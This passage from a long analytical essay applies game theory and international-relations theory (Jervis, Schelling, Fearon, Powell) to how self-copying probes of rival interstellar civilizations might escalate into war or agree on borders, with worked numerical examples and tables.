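The probes in the scene around the half-mined star are light-minutes or light-hours from the rival's machines. Neither side has a Dyson sphere, a network of distant sensors or billions of scattered habitats. A newly arrived probe also lacks the nearby supplies, cover and fortifications that a defender on Earth can often rely on. Millidge says that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars or within a divided galaxy, though he still gives defence a small advantage. He also expects short wars in galaxies that two colonizers reach at about the same time.

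The assumption of equal strength is weak here too. If both sides' machines double in number every ten years and one side arrived a century before the other, the earlier side will have about 1,000 times as many machines. This advantage is brief compared with millions of years of settlement, because both sides will eventually run out of asteroids to convert. But while it lasts, the earlier side could destroy the later one and lose almost nothing. Fear of such an attack could itself start a war, which is a problem of escalation.

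Help wouldn't arrive in time to change the result. At 0.5c, reinforcements from a galaxy 8 million light-years away need 16 million years. The same delay limits what the winner gains, because the rival has had time to fortify the territory beyond its newly settled galaxies. In Olson's default case at 0.5c, the vulnerable zone between the front and the developed territory behind it is 50 million light-years, or about six galaxies, deep. If development takes 10 million years instead of 100 million, the zone is less than one galaxy deep. A civilization can therefore make its border safer by developing each place sooner, without expanding any faster.

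Winning early is also worth more if defence is dominant later. Wiblin expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it, so a skirmish between a few thousand machines could decide who owns billions of stars for as long as those stars last. In the earlier example of 100 unclaimed systems, war ruined 40, which left each side with an expected 30. If two small groups of machines fight before anyone has built much, they might ruin none. Each side then has an even chance of winning all 100, for an expected 50, which is no worse on average than an equal split. Each side can also expect those 50 if bargaining over a border fails, so neither gains by accepting less than half.

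An invasion at the front doesn't need a special fleet. Expanding civilizations already make probes that can brake and build, because they use them to settle every new system. To attack, a civilization could send one of these probes to a system that its rival has just reached.

### What would keep the peace

In his talk *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, which Aaron King summarized, Sandberg listed several things that would stop war in space: flat borders with nearly equal technology, an advantage for the defender, and scorched earth. King's summary gives these only as headings, so the reasons that follow are a reconstruction.

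A flat border gives neither side an easy direction of attack, while territory that bulges into a rival's space can be attacked from several sides. The first-arrival line bends around a civilization that starts late, so its territory is more exposed as well as smaller. Even with equal technology, it would be weaker than a rival with 25 times as much space, as in Olson's example at 0.9c.

*Scorched earth* means that the losing side destroys what the attacker came to take. In the example where war ruins 40 systems, the loser might wreck half of the remaining 60 before it is defeated. The winner would keep 30, and each side's expected payoff from fighting would fall from 30 to 15. This deters an attacker that wants resources and knows about the plan beforehand, but it serves the aim of an attacker that only wants the rival gone.

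New settlements would also find a scorched-earth threat hard to carry out. They could destroy their machines, but an attacker would bring its own and mostly want the raw material. Blowing apart a planet like Earth takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a week, far more than a young settlement could supply. The threat therefore works best in developed territory, where an attacker already has little to gain.

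The talk's summary adds that mutually assured destruction doesn't work at large enough scales. Wiblin, by contrast, includes the ability to strike back among his four main defences, along with dispersal, sensors and forces to hunt down enemy probes. The two views are compatible if retaliation can hurt an attacker but can't destroy it. If the two sides are 2.5 million light-years apart, a laser fired in reply arrives at least five million years after the attacker fired, which gives the attacker ample time to move everything valuable away from its stars. The threat of retaliation would deter only an attacker that cares about losses so far in the future, as a long-lived AI might.

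### Attackers with other motives, and unequal ones

The economic argument applies to civilizations that fight for resources. In his interview, Sandberg describes a different kind of rival, radical negative utilitarians, who believe that reducing suffering matters above everything else. If they thought their neighbours were causing suffering on a large scale, they would have a reason to take resources away from them even if they lost a great deal themselves. He thinks they "would make very bad neighbours". Two such civilizations on opposite sides of a dispute could bombard each other indefinitely, since neither could destroy the other.

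Wiblin sees two restraints on ideological attackers. Other civilizations could see the war from far away and might intervene, though their help would take millions of years to arrive. An attacker who wants a neighbour to stop doing something could also often use fewer resources by offering a trade than by fighting. The second restraint seems stronger, but it fails if the attacker objects to the neighbour's existence.

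An attacker with far greater resources could also defeat a prepared defender. The two-billion-year estimate for sweeping a galaxy assumed one beam of 10³⁵ watts. A thousand such beams would take two million years, although beams from more distant galaxies would need larger mirrors. A civilization that has been expanding for a billion years longer than the defender may well have a thousand galaxies to draw on. An inexperienced civilization, however large, could lose most of its industry to the first strike if it still relies on planets and Dyson spheres.

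Millidge leaves out hacking and persuasion, apart from a brief argument that they would favour defence because cryptography does. That argument is weaker than his arguments from physics, because encryption protects messages from people who lack the key but can't protect a probe that misreads a message it has chosen to open. Probes that share a design would share its flaws, so if a rival found a signal that made one probe surrender, it could work on every probe of that type, and it would travel at lightspeed. Sending the same policy to every probe makes their behaviour consistent along the front but increases this risk.

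### Weapons that could end a whole galaxy

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone disputes defence-dominance more broadly, arguing that destructive technology will eventually outmatch any defence. He admits that most people he has discussed this with disagree. His list of possible weapons includes self-copying machines, *vacuum decay*, and strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact. In vacuum decay, a region of empty space drops to a lower energy state, and the change spreads outward at nearly lightspeed, destroying all matter it reaches. Stone guesses that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being real and a 100% chance of ending a galactic civilization if it began. His corresponding guesses are 20% and 80% for strange matter, and 100% and 75% for self-copying machines.

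Such weapons become more dangerous as the number of settlements grows. In the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, the philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple model with illustrative numbers. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone, and survivors can resettle any planet that fails. With one planet, the risk of total loss is about 10% per century. With six, it falls to about seven in a million, since either all six would have to fail in the same century or one would have to destroy everyone. With a million planets, it rises to 63%. A civilization with rivals also bears the risk from their settlements, which it can't regulate.

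Lukas Finnveden replied that a technologically advanced civilization could probably detect hostile self-copying machines and destroy them before they became powerful enough to threaten it. He also disputed Stone's 50% for vacuum decay, which was based on a survey of experts. Finnveden pointed out that the figure was for whether vacuum decay is possible in principle, and that the experts gave a much lower chance that any technology could trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physics permits but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Finnveden's argument is the stronger one, but it doesn't settle whether vacuum decay is also impossible to bring about in practice.

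Another commenter on Stone's post argued that all mature civilizations would know the same physics, so no attacker would have a decisive technical advantage. Equal knowledge helps against weapons that have a known defence, but it does not protect against vacuum decay. By 2026 Stone had come to think that physics probably favours the defender in ordinary space warfare. His estimate of the chance that galaxy-ending dangers are real still varied from day to day, between 20% and 70%.

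If a probe could set off vacuum decay at the border between two civilizations, it could eventually destroy both completely, and dispersal would save neither. The destruction could spread as far as the 16.7-billion-light-year limit on travel at lightspeed. Even the largest civilization in Hanson and colleagues' estimates, with 3×10⁷ galaxies, would fit in a sphere about 1.5 billion light-years in radius. Sandberg calls vacuum decay "only a local problem" because cosmic expansion carries regions beyond the 16.7-billion-light-year limit away too fast for the destruction to reach them.

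## How a meeting could escalate when neither side wants war

Two civilizations at a new border can both prefer peace and still end up at war, because each has to guess what the other will do. One cause is the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but such a fleet could also raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a large navy too, Britain thought it was meant for use against Britain, which Jervis thinks was partly right.

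*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's argument, says the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Both conditions make the dilemma severe at a new border, because newly arrived probes have few defences and the same machines can settle a system or invade it. If a rival builds thirty more probes, the other side cannot tell from the probes whether they are meant for settlement or invasion.

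### A game with two choices

Suppose two probes reach the same system, and each chooses once whether to hold back or launch a surprise strike. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. If only one strikes, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both strike, each gets 3.

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint is 10*p*, and the expected value of striking is 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 5*p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 60%. Although both sides prefer peace to any other outcome, a probe that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of holding back should strike, because the expected value of striking is 5.5 and that of restraint is 5.

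Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that Jervis retells. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. But a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one himself. If he voices his suspicion, the others have more reason to expect him to leave, and so more reason to leave first.

Now make defence strong, so that the striker gets only 4 and the struck side keeps 6. Restraint pays 10 if the rival holds back and 6 if it strikes, while striking pays 4 or 3. Restraint is better whatever the rival does. The two changes don't matter equally, as the table shows by making them one at a time:

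| | Striker gets | Struck side gets | When restraint is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defence | 8 | 0 | Rival at least 60% likely to hold back |
| Strike less profitable | 4 | 0 | Rival at least 33% likely to hold back |
| Strike survivable | 8 | 6 | Always |
| Strong defence | 4 | 6 | Always |

Making a strike survivable removes the reason to strike first, even if striking stays profitable. This agrees with Jervis, who thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait and see what the other side does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore small disturbances on the Continent because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would already be in serious danger by the time an aggressor had shown its intentions, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs.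 Britain rejected this claim.

Like Austria, a single probe can lose everything it has within hours. Its civilization is closer to Britain's position. If the probe's defeat leads to the loss of a whole galaxy, a civilization with 100,000 galaxies, the low end of Hanson and colleagues' range, loses a hundred-thousandth of its territory. Instructions that tell each probe to protect itself will therefore make it strike sooner than its civilization would want. But the civilization can accept only so much risk, because every probe carries the same instructions. If two civilizations whose homes are a billion light-years apart each expand at 0.5c, first contacts will occur in about 4,000 galaxies along their border. A policy that led to the loss of all of them would reduce the territory of a civilization with 100,000 galaxies by 4%.

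### The fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling asks whether such fear can build on itself between two players who calculate correctly.

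He found that it can't, although it can suddenly lead them to war. In his model, each player has a known chance *P* of attacking even after deciding not to, through irrationality or a mistake. A player should hold back as long as the other player's *P*/(1 − *P*) is smaller than the loss from attacking needlessly divided by the loss from failing to attack when the other does. In the game with weak defence, these losses are 2 and 3, so the limit for *P* is 40%. If both sides have a 39% chance of attacking by mistake, both still choose restraint. If one side's chance rises to 41%, the other strikes in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and strikes too.

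The unreliable side suffers from this as well. With a 41% chance of attacking by mistake, it would average about 9.2 against a rival that always held back, but it gets 3 once the rival strikes to protect itself. It therefore gains by making its probes visibly less capable of a surprise attack. The rival gains too, and may want to pay for the change. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling 2005) presents such cooperation with an enemy as part of a serious military policy.

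Schelling also lets the players take turns, with a small chance of a mistaken attack at every turn. These chances accumulate over a long game, and if the total is too high, whoever moves first attacks at once. With the payoffs used here, a side that strikes on its own turn is certain to get 8. Waiting is better only if the chance that the rival never attacks by mistake is above 80%. With a risk of 1% per turn, that chance falls below 80% after 23 turns. If two settlements remain open to surprise attack for 10,000 years, each has to keep its yearly risk of a mistaken attack below about one in 45,000. Settlements that fortify sooner can tolerate a higher yearly risk.

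Fear builds on itself if it raises the chance of a mistake. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to shoot too. Schelling's mechanical version of this is a warning system. A system that rarely misses a real attack will also raise more false alarms, and each may set off a "retaliation" against a rival that has done nothing. When the danger seems to grow, each side makes its system more sensitive, which makes each side more dangerous to the other.

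Suppose each side's chance of a false alarm is 2% plus half of its rival's chance. Both chances then settle at 4%. If each side instead adds nine tenths of its rival's chance, both settle at 20%, and if each adds the whole of it, the risk keeps rising until there is a war. Schelling's condition for a stable balance is that the product of the two response rates (the multiple of its rival's chance that each side adds) is less than 1. A side that reacts weakly can therefore offset one that reacts strongly. If one side adds 1.2 times its rival's chance and the other adds half, their chances settle at 11% and 7.5% respectively.

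Both sides would be safer if they made their systems less sensitive. But such an agreement would be hard to check, because sensitivity depends on the rule for interpreting the evidence, which an inspector can't see by looking at the sensors. In probes, that rule is a software setting.

### How it could happen at a border

In the scene around the half-mined star, a few of the rival's machines change course towards the newcomer. They may just be going to an asteroid in that direction. The newcomer moves some of its machines to guard its factory. The rival sees machines gathering near its mines and builds more, and the newcomer takes this as confirmation that the first move was hostile.

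A default policy can make this worse by leaving out the peaceful option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the case in which neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

Distance also makes each side's information out of date. Suppose two equally strong settlements are 20 light-years apart and each doubles its machines every ten years. Each sees the other as it was 20 years ago, with a quarter of its present strength. Both may conclude that they have a four-to-one lead that won't last, which would strongly tempt them to strike at once. An attacking force that travels at 0.5c takes another 40 years to arrive, by which time the target has 64 times as many machines as the attacker saw. A probe can correct for the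 delay only by guessing how fast the rival grows, and it can't tell whether the rival has noticed it. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that a civilization that spots another has at least the light-travel time to prepare before the other can know about it.

The last step is an automatic response. If a probe is programmed to fire on any craft approaching above a certain speed, a navigation error can start a war. The probe often has time to ask first. If it sees a craft set out towards it from a base some light-years away, it can question either the base or the craft. The base's answer arrives before the craft only if the craft is slower than a third of lightspeed, but the craft's own answer always arrives first. Over ten light-years, a craft at 0.5c gives ten years of warning, and its answer arrives more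 than three years before it does. At 0.9c, the answer arrives only three weeks before the craft.

The two sides may not understand each other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that humans could translate an alien message at all. But a craft can answer a warning signal without language by turning aside. This works for ships and missiles, but not for a laser beam, which would hit before the target could send a warning.

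### Retaliation after a mistake

Under many simple policies, a probe copies its rival's last move, a rule game theorists call *tit-for-tat*. This rewards restraint and punishes attack, and two probes that follow it can stay at peace indefinitely if neither ever misreads the other.

Suppose the first game, with weak defence, is repeated many times, and one probe mistakes a harmless manoeuvre for a strike. It strikes back in the next round. The rival, which had not struck, retaliates in the round after. The two then take turns striking and average 4 per round instead of 10, until there is another misreading. That may restore the peace, or it may lead both to strike in every round, for 3 each. In the long run, any chance of misreading, however small, leaves each side striking half the time, for an average of 5.25. A rule that answers one strike with permanent war does even worse, because both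 sides end up with 3 per round.

Forgiveness repairs most of the damage. If each side misreads the other in 1% of rounds and lets some apparent strikes pass at random, the long-run averages are:

| Rule that both sides follow | Share of rounds in which each side holds back | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every apparent strike | 50% | 5.25 |
| Forgive one in ten | 92% | 9.1 |
| Forgive one in three | 98% | 9.8 |

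A forgiving rule might invite attack, but it can forgive a lot before it does. With the payoffs above, even a rival that is never punished gets only 8 by striking, less than the 10 it gets from peace. If striking a restrained opponent yielded 12 instead, constant aggression would do better than peace only against a probe that forgave more than 78% of strikes.

Delaying retaliation gives a side time to collect more evidence. If a probe misreads one round in 100 as a strike, and misreadings are independent, waiting for two apparent strikes in a row cuts the chance of a false reply to one in 10,000. Misreadings may not be independent, though, because a faulty sensor can produce the same false reading twice. A rival that knows the rule can also strike every second round without punishment. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, notes that a side loses little by delaying its reply across interstellar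 distances. When weapons take decades to arrive, it doesn't need to keep forces on constant alert.

Limiting each reply to a proportion of the perceived loss can stop a feud from growing. Suppose an accident destroys 100 machines, and each side overestimates its losses by 20%. If each replies in full, the first reply destroys 120 machines, the second 144, and the tenth about 620. If each destroys only half of what it believes it has lost, every reply is 60% as large as the blow before it, and the feud dies out after destroying about 250 machines in all. Schelling similarly concludes, in his discussion of limited nuclear reprisal, that an exchange of equal blows may taper off or escalate sharply, because neither side fully understands how the other reacts.

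A probe can also limit where it retaliates. Smith and Traphagan's *First, Do Nothing* recommends that humanity respond to first contact with passive neutrality, since nobody knows which signals might provoke an attack. *We Come in Peace?*, a 2021 article in the journal *Space Policy*, recommends threatening even irrational aggression, but only on one's own territory. Such threats deter more than neutrality does, but two probes that have just met may disagree about whose territory they are in.

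All these rules assume that a probe survives the first attack. A probe can risk forgiving an attack if it has hidden a few dormant copies in the outer parts of the system, but not if it keeps everything in one factory, because a single attack could destroy it.

### Hunters in the dark and buffer zones

*Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), a poster for an astronomy conference, applies game theory to self-copying probes built to destroy others. Suppose two species of such probes meet and any attack reveals the attacker, so a probe that fires risks being the next target. As both species reproduce, they might end up in separate regions, with an empty zone between them about as wide as the distance at which one probe can detect another. A probe that settled any closer to the enemy would be visible and would soon be destroyed, while copying would replace losses further back. Each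 side would be safer with more probes, so both would have reason to keep building until resources ran out.

This arms race wastes material, but it may not make war more likely. Schelling warns that limits on weapons, usually thought to make war less likely, can have the opposite effect when surprise attack is considered. Suppose each attacking probe has an even chance of destroying one enemy probe. If both sides have 20, a surprise attack leaves the victim with about 10. If both have 2,000, it leaves about 1,000. A low limit could therefore make a disarming strike more tempting, because fewer probes would survive to retaliate.

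Fighting would create an empty zone of this kind, but two civilizations could also leave one on purpose. The main benefit would be giving each side enough warning to question an approaching craft. A zone ten light-years wide across the middle of a galaxy like the Milky Way would contain about one in 8,000 of the galaxy's stars. In the earlier example, leaving a zone a whole galaxy deep would mean giving up about 4,000 galaxies.

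A buffer that only one side controls can cause the trouble it was meant to prevent. Jervis writes that states often try to control or neutralize the areas on their borders, which alarms others who have interests there or feel more exposed. The buffer also becomes something to protect. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the army found a new region it had to hold to guard the gateways of India, which were "getting further and further away from India". A probe that fortifies a buffer may soon try to secure another one beyond it for the same reason.

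A probe could mistake an empty region for a defensive buffer, and conclude that a rival is afraid or hostile, when the rival has simply stopped expanding there. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024), in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, simulated civilizations spreading across a galaxy of 200 habitable planets and fighting whenever two wanted the same one. Even the dominant civilizations left large gaps, and small ones survived in them. The gaps appeared because settlements had run out of colonization attempts or had no suitable planets nearby.

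### The dark forest argument

Some writers think that restraint is a mistake from the start. The *dark forest* argument takes its name from a novel by Liu Cixin. The Higgs Centre's *The Fermi Paradox*, a web page from the University of Edinburgh, compares civilizations to hunters in a forest at night who dare not light a torch. The argument for striking first runs as follows:

1. A civilization cares more about surviving than about anything it could gain from a neighbour.
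2. It can't find out what the neighbour intends, or be sure that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful.
3. A weaker neighbour may overtake it before it notices.
4. It can destroy the neighbour completely, at little cost and without punishment.
5. The neighbour can reason in the same way, so waiting gives it the chance to strike first.

The conclusion is that a civilization should destroy any other as soon as it finds one. Gwern's *Colder Wars* defends a version of this, arguing that mutual deterrence won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain.

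Korhonen mainly attacks the fourth premise. He points out that American strategists made the same case against the Soviet Union. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed starting a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious menace. The proposal lost, partly on moral grounds and partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through. An interstellar attacker has the same problem. It has to identify every important target from old information, hit them all, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and escape punishment by anyone else who sees the attack. If it is 95% sure of each of these, the chance that something goes wrong is

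1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

At 90% it is 34%. The target may also be bait, set out by a stronger civilization that wants to find aggressive neighbours and destroy them.

A few survivors could be enough for revenge. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people could grow to seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen mistakenly calculates a little over 700). Machines can multiply much faster. If one probe survived and the number of probes doubled every ten years, there would be about a million after two centuries.

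This shows that a first strike is risky, but not that waiting is safer. A civilization that puts the risk of a devastating attack by its neighbour at 30% might accept an 18.5% risk of retaliation. But Korhonen's four difficulties would also hinder an attack by the neighbour, which reduces the risk of waiting. His calculation also assumes that the four are independent, but an attacker with excellent intelligence would probably do well on all of them.

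Korhonen sets aside irrational attackers and civilizations that expand exponentially, the latter because nobody has seen any sign of them in our galaxy. His argument about survivors is stronger against an expanding rival, because no single strike can destroy a civilization with settlements in thousands of galaxies. But at one star, a probe might wipe out a newcomer before it has made its first copy, and so decide who gets the rest of the galaxy. This limited version of the dark forest argument is the one a default policy has to deal with.

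Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, tested the second and third premises in a simulation. (In a *Hobbesian trap*, each side attacks because it fears that the other will.) Two civilizations grow in technology at different rates, and each can attack, hide or do nothing. An indifferent civilization loses nothing by attacking, while a mildly moral one loses a tenth of what it would lose if it were destroyed. When a weaker civilization might overtake a stronger one, the stronger one always attacks if it is indifferent, but never attacks if it is mildly moral, treats its rival as a reasoning player and knows that the rival is mildly moral too. If it instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is indifferent, it attacks in up to 23% of cases, with a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points.

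The result supports the claim that uncertainty about motives can make a fairly decent civilization attack. It gives less support to the fourth premise, because the simulation assumes that premise. Simulated attacks arrive instantly, and the stronger side always destroys the weaker one completely. The indifferent civilizations are also an extreme case, since real weapons use up machines and energy.

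The philosopher Steven Firth disputes the first premise. According to Koberlein (2023), in *First contact could turn out well for humanity*, Firth argues that the trap exists only because both sides would rather be safe than sorry. In the game with weak defence, a player who looks only at the worst case strikes, because 3 is better than 0, but a player who also counts the benefits of peace holds back if the rival is likely enough to do the same. Firth thinks this is likely because any civilization that can cross interstellar space evolved in the same physical universe, needed cooperation to develop technology, and has probably survived serious crises. Lane adds in *Self-Preservation and Information* that other civilizations are valuable sources of information as well as dangerous, so destroying one means losing what could be learned from it.

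Firth's evidence is weaker if the rival is an AI that nobody meant to release. Its makers had to cooperate to build it, but that is weak evidence of how the AI treats strangers. The benefits of peace don't depend on the AI's history, though, because any AI that wants resources can lose them in a war.

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker 2024) revisits Jebari's earlier argument about contact and suggests how two civilizations might avoid war. If one civilization is found nearby, there are probably many others still unseen, and their presence may prevent the two from destroying each other. Korhonen likewise thinks that witnesses would have reason to act against a proven aggressor. At a border between two large civilizations, the likeliest witnesses are the victim's own settlements around other stars. Light from an attack reaches a settlement ten light-years away in ten years, and no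 ship the attacker sends can get there first.

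## How two civilizations could agree on a border

Two civilizations that avoid war still have to divide the space between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war wastes resources, both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division a war would produce. He therefore asks what could prevent such an agreement.

Suppose civilizations A and B dispute 100 star systems with even odds of victory, as in the earlier example, and fighting uses up resources worth 20 systems to each side. Each again expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 systems from war, so both prefer any border that gives A between 30 and 70. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and war costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of what they dispute, both prefer peace when A's share is between

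*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

The width of this range equals the total that the war would use up or destroy on both sides, here 40 systems. A war that would destroy little, such as a skirmish between newly arrived machines, therefore leaves only a narrow range to bargain over.

The calculation assumes that neither side likes gambling, and Fearon notes that dislike of risk widens the range of borders both would accept. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would hold out for 30 systems, but a society that mainly wants to survive might accept fewer. Fearon attributes wars between rational opponents to hidden information, unenforceable promises and, with less conviction, goods that cannot be divided.

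### Hidden strength

If A and B are both certain of victory, each expects 80 systems from war, and no border can give 80 to both. Given these losses from war, some agreement remains possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140%. For example, both could be almost 70% confident.

Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If A and B disagree, each must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to lie.

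Suppose B may have a reserve of dormant probes hidden far from the disputed stars. With the reserve, B would win a war 70% of the time and expects to get 50 systems from fighting. Without it, B would win 30% of the time and expects 10. A thinks there is a 25% chance that the reserve exists. If A offers 50 systems, B accepts whether or not it has the reserve, and A keeps 50. If A offers just over 10, B accepts only if it has no reserve. A then keeps almost 90 systems if there is no reserve and expects 10 from war if there is, for an average of about 70. A therefore does better with the low offer, which leads to war a quarter of the time even though neither side has miscalculated.

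B can't prevent this by announcing its reserve, because it would make the same announcement if it had none. It could show A the dormant probes, but A might then destroy them. Fearon describes a similar problem before Japan's war with Russia in 1904. Japan had much better intelligence about the balance of forces. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan wouldn't dare attack. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

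States also fight to look tough in later disputes. This motive should be weak near the midpoint between the two civilizations' homes, where news of one meeting can't reach the next in time to affect it. The motive would be stronger further out along the border.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) doubts that hidden information explains long wars, because each side usually learns how strong the other is within a few years of fighting. If he is right, a war over B's reserve should end soon after the reserve appears, and a border war that lasts for centuries probably has another cause.

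### Promises that nobody can enforce

A and B may fail to agree even if they know each other's strength exactly. Suppose A's factories copy themselves faster, so that its chance of winning will rise from 50% to 80% if both sides wait. A will then expect 60 systems from war and B will expect none. A won't accept fewer than 60 in a later deal, which leaves at most 40 for B. B can expect 30 by fighting now, so it may attack if it thinks a later deal would give it less than that.

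B's choice depends on how the two would later divide what they save by avoiding war, which is worth 40 systems. If they split the saving equally, A ends up with 80 systems and B with 20, so B should fight now. B should wait only if it expects to get at least 30 systems, which is three quarters of the saving. A would gladly promise B 35 systems to prevent an early war. But once A is stronger, it can demand more, and B will give way because it has nothing to gain from fighting.

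Fearon writes that the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept". He thinks such fears made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia was growing stronger. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the sides would save by avoiding war. In this example, that happens if A's chance of winning will rise above 90%. A could then expect more than 70 systems from a later war, so B could not believe a promise to leave it 30.

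A could avoid an early attack by limiting its own growth, or by giving B some factories so that both grow at the same rate. Fearon notes that European powers once did something similar, when states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too.

Fortification can also remove the need for a promise. Suppose A and B each hold 50 systems, and defences have raised A's expected losses from war from 20 systems to 50. Even with an 80% chance of winning, A expects only 30 systems from war, so it does better to keep its 50. The most dangerous period is therefore between the meeting and the completion of these defences. The border must also be easy to guard, because, as Powell points out, a state may prefer war if permanent deterrence takes more resources than an attempt to remove the threat. In the original example, a side that holds 50 systems and must use the output of more than 20 of them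 to guard the border would do better to fight, if victory made the guards unnecessary.

A first-strike advantage also narrows the range of borders both sides would accept. If whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, each side needs at least 45 systems to be content with peace. Above 70%, no border satisfies both. Fearon thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. He also doubts that two parties in a stag hunt would have trouble agreeing on restraint, since they could talk. Probes that don't yet share a language are an exception.

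Some territory gives its owner an advantage in the next dispute. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A star system with most of the region's metal could cause the same problem. Fearon argues that war is possible in such cases only if the smallest feasible transfer sharply changes the odds of winning, so A and B might trade asteroids when trading whole systems would be too risky. They could also destroy the territory's military value, as Schelling suggests two countries may have to do if they want to keep an island out of military use.

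Schelling also recommends dividing a promise into small steps. If two donors each promise to give a million dollars to charity provided the other does, each may be tempted to cheat. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one contribution. Two probes could leave a disputed system in the same way, taking turns giving up one asteroid at a time.

### Goods that do not divide

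A and B might both want the same black hole as an energy source. Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because the sides can take turns, compensate each other or draw lots. Mafia families, for instance, used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Suppose the black hole is worth 100 systems to each side and the odds and costs of war are unchanged. A coin toss gives each side an expected 50, compared with 30 from war. But the loser gets nothing and could still expect 30 by fighting. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as another problem of unenforceable promises. The winner could solve it by giving the loser territory elsewhere worth at least 30 systems. They wouldn't need a third party to toss the coin. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that both sides could use the same natural source of randomness, which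 might be radio noise from a distant galaxy.

People don't always respond to such offers. Toft argues in *Grounds for Hope* that evolution may have made human fighters insensitive to material incentives, and that proposals to divide land can deepen their resentment. An AI with a simple goal has no obvious reason to react this way, but its makers might have given it their own attachment to territory.

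### Choosing a point in the range

A range from 30 to 70 leaves 40 systems in dispute. A side could try to settle the dispute by fixing its demand in advance, but this also risks war. Schelling proposed that bargainers often settle on a *focal point*, an outcome so conspicuous that each expects the other to expect it.

Schelling asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies on a map with a river. Without communicating, each had to draw the line their troops would occupy, and the armies would fight unless the lines matched. Of the 22 people who commanded the first army, 14 chose the river. Among the people who didn't, only one of the 56 possible pairings between the two sides produced a match. Schelling thinks focal points still matter when the parties can talk, because a side that makes a concession needs an obvious place to stop. A bargainer who retreats from 60% to 50% can hold firm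 there, but one who retreats to 49% will seem likely to give up more.

The line between the places each civilization reached first could serve as an interstellar border, as rivers do between countries. Probes can often detect who is already present, so they can apply this rule without measuring anyone's strength or waiting for news from elsewhere. Thousands of separate first contacts could therefore produce one consistent border. But the sides may disagree about whether a claim requires only arrival or finished development, and a civilization that started late gets little territory.

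An equal split also stands out. When Schelling asked people to divide $100 without communicating, 36 of 40 claimed $50. But A and B would have to decide whether to count star systems, metal or starlight, and the split they choose could depend on what other facts they know. When Schelling's subjects had to share a $25 tax and knew that their incomes were $100 and $150, most divided it in proportion to income. After he added details about family size and spending, most split it equally. These were informal experiments on people with a shared culture. Two alien civilizations would share only physics and mathematics, which probably favours simple ratios and visible boundaries.

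A third rule gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning a war. The table compares the rules when A reached 65 of the 100 systems first and war still costs each side 20:

| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both prefer to war | First-arrival line | Equal shares | Shares by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 to 45 | A gets 65; B prefers war | A gets 50; B prefers war | A gets 25; both prefer peace |
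| 50% | 30 to 70 | A gets 65; both prefer peace | A gets 50; both prefer peace | A gets 50; both prefer peace |
| 80% | 60 to 100 | A gets 65; both prefer peace | A gets 50; A prefers war | A gets 80; both prefer peace |

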